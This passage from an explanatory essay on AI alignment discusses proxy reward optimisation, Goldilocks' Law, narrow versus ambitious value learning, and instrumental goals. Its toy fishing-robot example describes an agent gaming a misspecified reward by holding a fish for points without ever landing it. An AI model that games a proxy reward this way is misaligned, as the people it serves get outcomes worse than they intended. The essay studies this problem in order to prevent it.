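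Developers of language models do something similar when they keep a model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*, that optimising a proxy by the right limited amount can do better than not optimising at all, even if the proxy contains very little information about what people want. The law guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the conflated proxy in the three-state example isn't one, at least from the starting point described next.

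If the agent picks one of the three policies at random, with equal chances, it earns 2.9 points per step on average. Now suppose it favours policies with a higher proxy average, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy average}}$. A larger $\lambda$ means harder optimisation.

| $\lambda$ | True average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 |

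Any optimisation makes things worse here, because the policy that scores highest on the proxy is the worst one. Limiting optimisation can keep a good starting policy from getting much worse, but it can't make this proxy useful. It also prevents a more capable agent from achieving all it could with a good reward function.

### Serving smaller goals

Paul Christiano suggested another way to avoid the problem in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015). An ambitious system tries to learn what a person ultimately wants and then works out how to achieve it, while a narrow one learns what she is trying to do at the moment, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Many of these narrow goals are means, but that matters less if she decides what comes next, because she can drop a means when it stops being useful.

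Limiting the fishing robot's task to landing one fish can improve its behavior, depending on how the task ends. If the robot still gets 48 points for every step it holds the fish and has no deadline, it never lands the fish. If it has a deadline of ten steps after the bite and gets no credit for later fish, it holds the fish for nine steps and lands it on the tenth, because landing earns far more than holding for one more step. Over many fish, it then earns 9.0 points per step, compared with the best possible 9.8. The conflation remains, but the deadline limits the loss to 0.8 points per step.

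In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) describe a different advantage. Someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake may not care whether the oven melts afterwards. But if she is buying cocoa as a step towards the cake, she has to leave the oven and the eggs intact, because a means comes with an unstated condition not to ruin the rest of the plan. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an AI system might be safer if it pursued all its goals as means, even without a final goal above them.

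A robot that treated a fish only as a means to something else would let someone land it. But standard reward learning fails to make a system treat means as means, and designers would need to do that to build such a robot. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal is a research idea and doesn't include a method for training one.

Narrow goals also leave more decisions to people. If Alice asks her assistant to buy vegetables each week, she won't be stuck with dinners she dislikes, because she can change the order. But the assistant won't look for the healthy ice cream unless she thinks to ask for it.
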